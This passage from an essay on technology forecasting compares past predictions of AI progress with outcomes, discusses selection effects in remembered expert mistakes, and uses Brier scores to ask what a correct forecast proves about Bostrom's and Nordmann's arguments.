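Todd scored recent forecasts of AI progress by several kinds of people, including himself. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the one group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

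| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
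| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Company leaders | Various advances within six months | Usually within six to 18 months |

The researchers' forecast seems to have been off by about 28 years. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he erred partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but his forecasts were still too low.

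Todd's title is a little too strong, because the result depends on the questions and on who answers them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different survey. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters were close on several other tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. An earlier survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers and judged them "just right" overall.

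Some forecasts were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, made dozens of checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, but he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on the economy so soon.

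The record shows that a sceptic could not safely treat low expert forecasts as an upper limit on what AI might do, though it does not show that people always underestimate technology.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten ones

People who defend speculative technologies like to quote experts who dismissed something shortly before it happened. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article doubting that people would ever build a practical flying machine. He argued that as a machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than the area of its wings. The Wright brothers flew that December. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later.

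Optimistic forecasts have failed just as badly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and more than seventy years later no fusion power station sells electricity. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent failures, including forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only one of its five settled forecasts, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

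We can't use these lists to estimate how often dismissals or promises are wrong, because nobody chose the examples at random. People remember mistaken dismissals because they make good stories, but few can name a scientist who correctly dismissed a perpetual motion machine. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions, 950 of them correctly, and people remember all 50 mistakes but only one in a hundred of the correct dismissals. They would then remember about 60 dismissals, of which 50, or about 84%, were wrong, although the experts were wrong only 5% of the time.

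The same selection effect works against believers when somebody collects failed promises. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" public predictions, and bold claims with short deadlines attract attention partly because they are extreme. This may be why four of its five settled forecasts were too optimistic, while most of the forecasts Todd checked were too cautious. Selection also affects the dispute between Bostrom and Nordmann, which is more interesting in 2026 because AI has advanced so far. If molecular assemblers had arrived instead, people would now be rereading a different part of Nordmann's paper.

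To avoid the effect, we have to start from a complete list that somebody wrote beforehand. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, from two-way pocket phones to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had experts judge the whole list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct.

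Albright's result covers only one list, but it fits the record of Bostrom's article. Computing had the steadiest trend to extrapolate, and Bostrom's hardware forecast was the part that came true almost to the year. Albright's result also suggests that "very likely", from people who think about the future for a living, can mean less than an even chance. More recent forecasters have also overestimated progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores a large tournament on risks to humanity, mentions that participants had expected climate technology to develop faster by 2024 than it did.

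### What a correct forecast proves

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. We count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract it from the probability, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain a probability of 90% scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

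Always answering 50% therefore guarantees a score of 0.25. This avoids very bad scores but makes no use of what the forecaster knows. If one in ten speculative inventions arrives by its deadline, a forecaster who says 10% every time will average a better score, 0.09. A cruder measure is how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50%, which someone who always answers 50% never is. For the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports an average of 75% of days on the right side, against 47% by chance.

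Suppose three people in 2006 each chose a single probability and gave it to each of Nordmann's four technologies arriving by the end of 2026. On strict definitions, none has arrived. If general-purpose AI counts, one has, and if speech implants that work at a third of normal speaking speed also count, two have.

| Probability given to each | Score if none arrived | Score if one arrived | Score if two arrived |
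|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.245 | 0.49 |

The scores depend heavily on what we count as success. If one of the four inventions counts as having arrived, the confident sceptic at 1% does barely better than the person who always says 50%. If two count, the person at 50% wins, but this does not vindicate equal probability, because the result comes from choosing four cases of which two succeeded. Suppose all three people had also given their usual answers for six other inventions, such as fusion power stations and cures for ageing in pets, and none of the six had arrived. Over the ten cases, the person at 50% would still score 0.25, while the person at 10% would improve from 0.41 to 0.17.

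The progress of AI cannot justify the inference that Nordmann attributed to Bostrom, that a technology is as likely as not because nobody can rule it out. Anyone who accepts this inference must give the same odds to molecular assemblers and immortality, and a millwright in 1600 who knew no reason to reject a perpetual motion machine would have had to give it those odds too. Since the inference leads to the same odds for technologies that succeed and those that fail, a success is no evidence that people can use it to distinguish them.

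The outcome also does not refute someone who gave it a low probability for good reasons. An event with a probability of 12.5% should happen one time in eight. Davidson's method gave a 12.5% probability that human-level machines, on the strictest definition, would arrive before 2056. If they do, that will count somewhat against the estimate, since a forecast of 50% would have given the outcome four times the probability. But it will not show that someone who in 2006 knew only the record of failure should have said 50%.

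Bostrom's hardware argument deserves more credit than a lucky guess because it used a measured trend, and an end to that trend would have been evidence against him. Still, his date was accurate partly because two errors happened to cancel out. He was also right that the software problem might be solved within fifty years, but researchers solved it by a method he had not described, so we learn little from their success about whether his two proposed routes would have worked.
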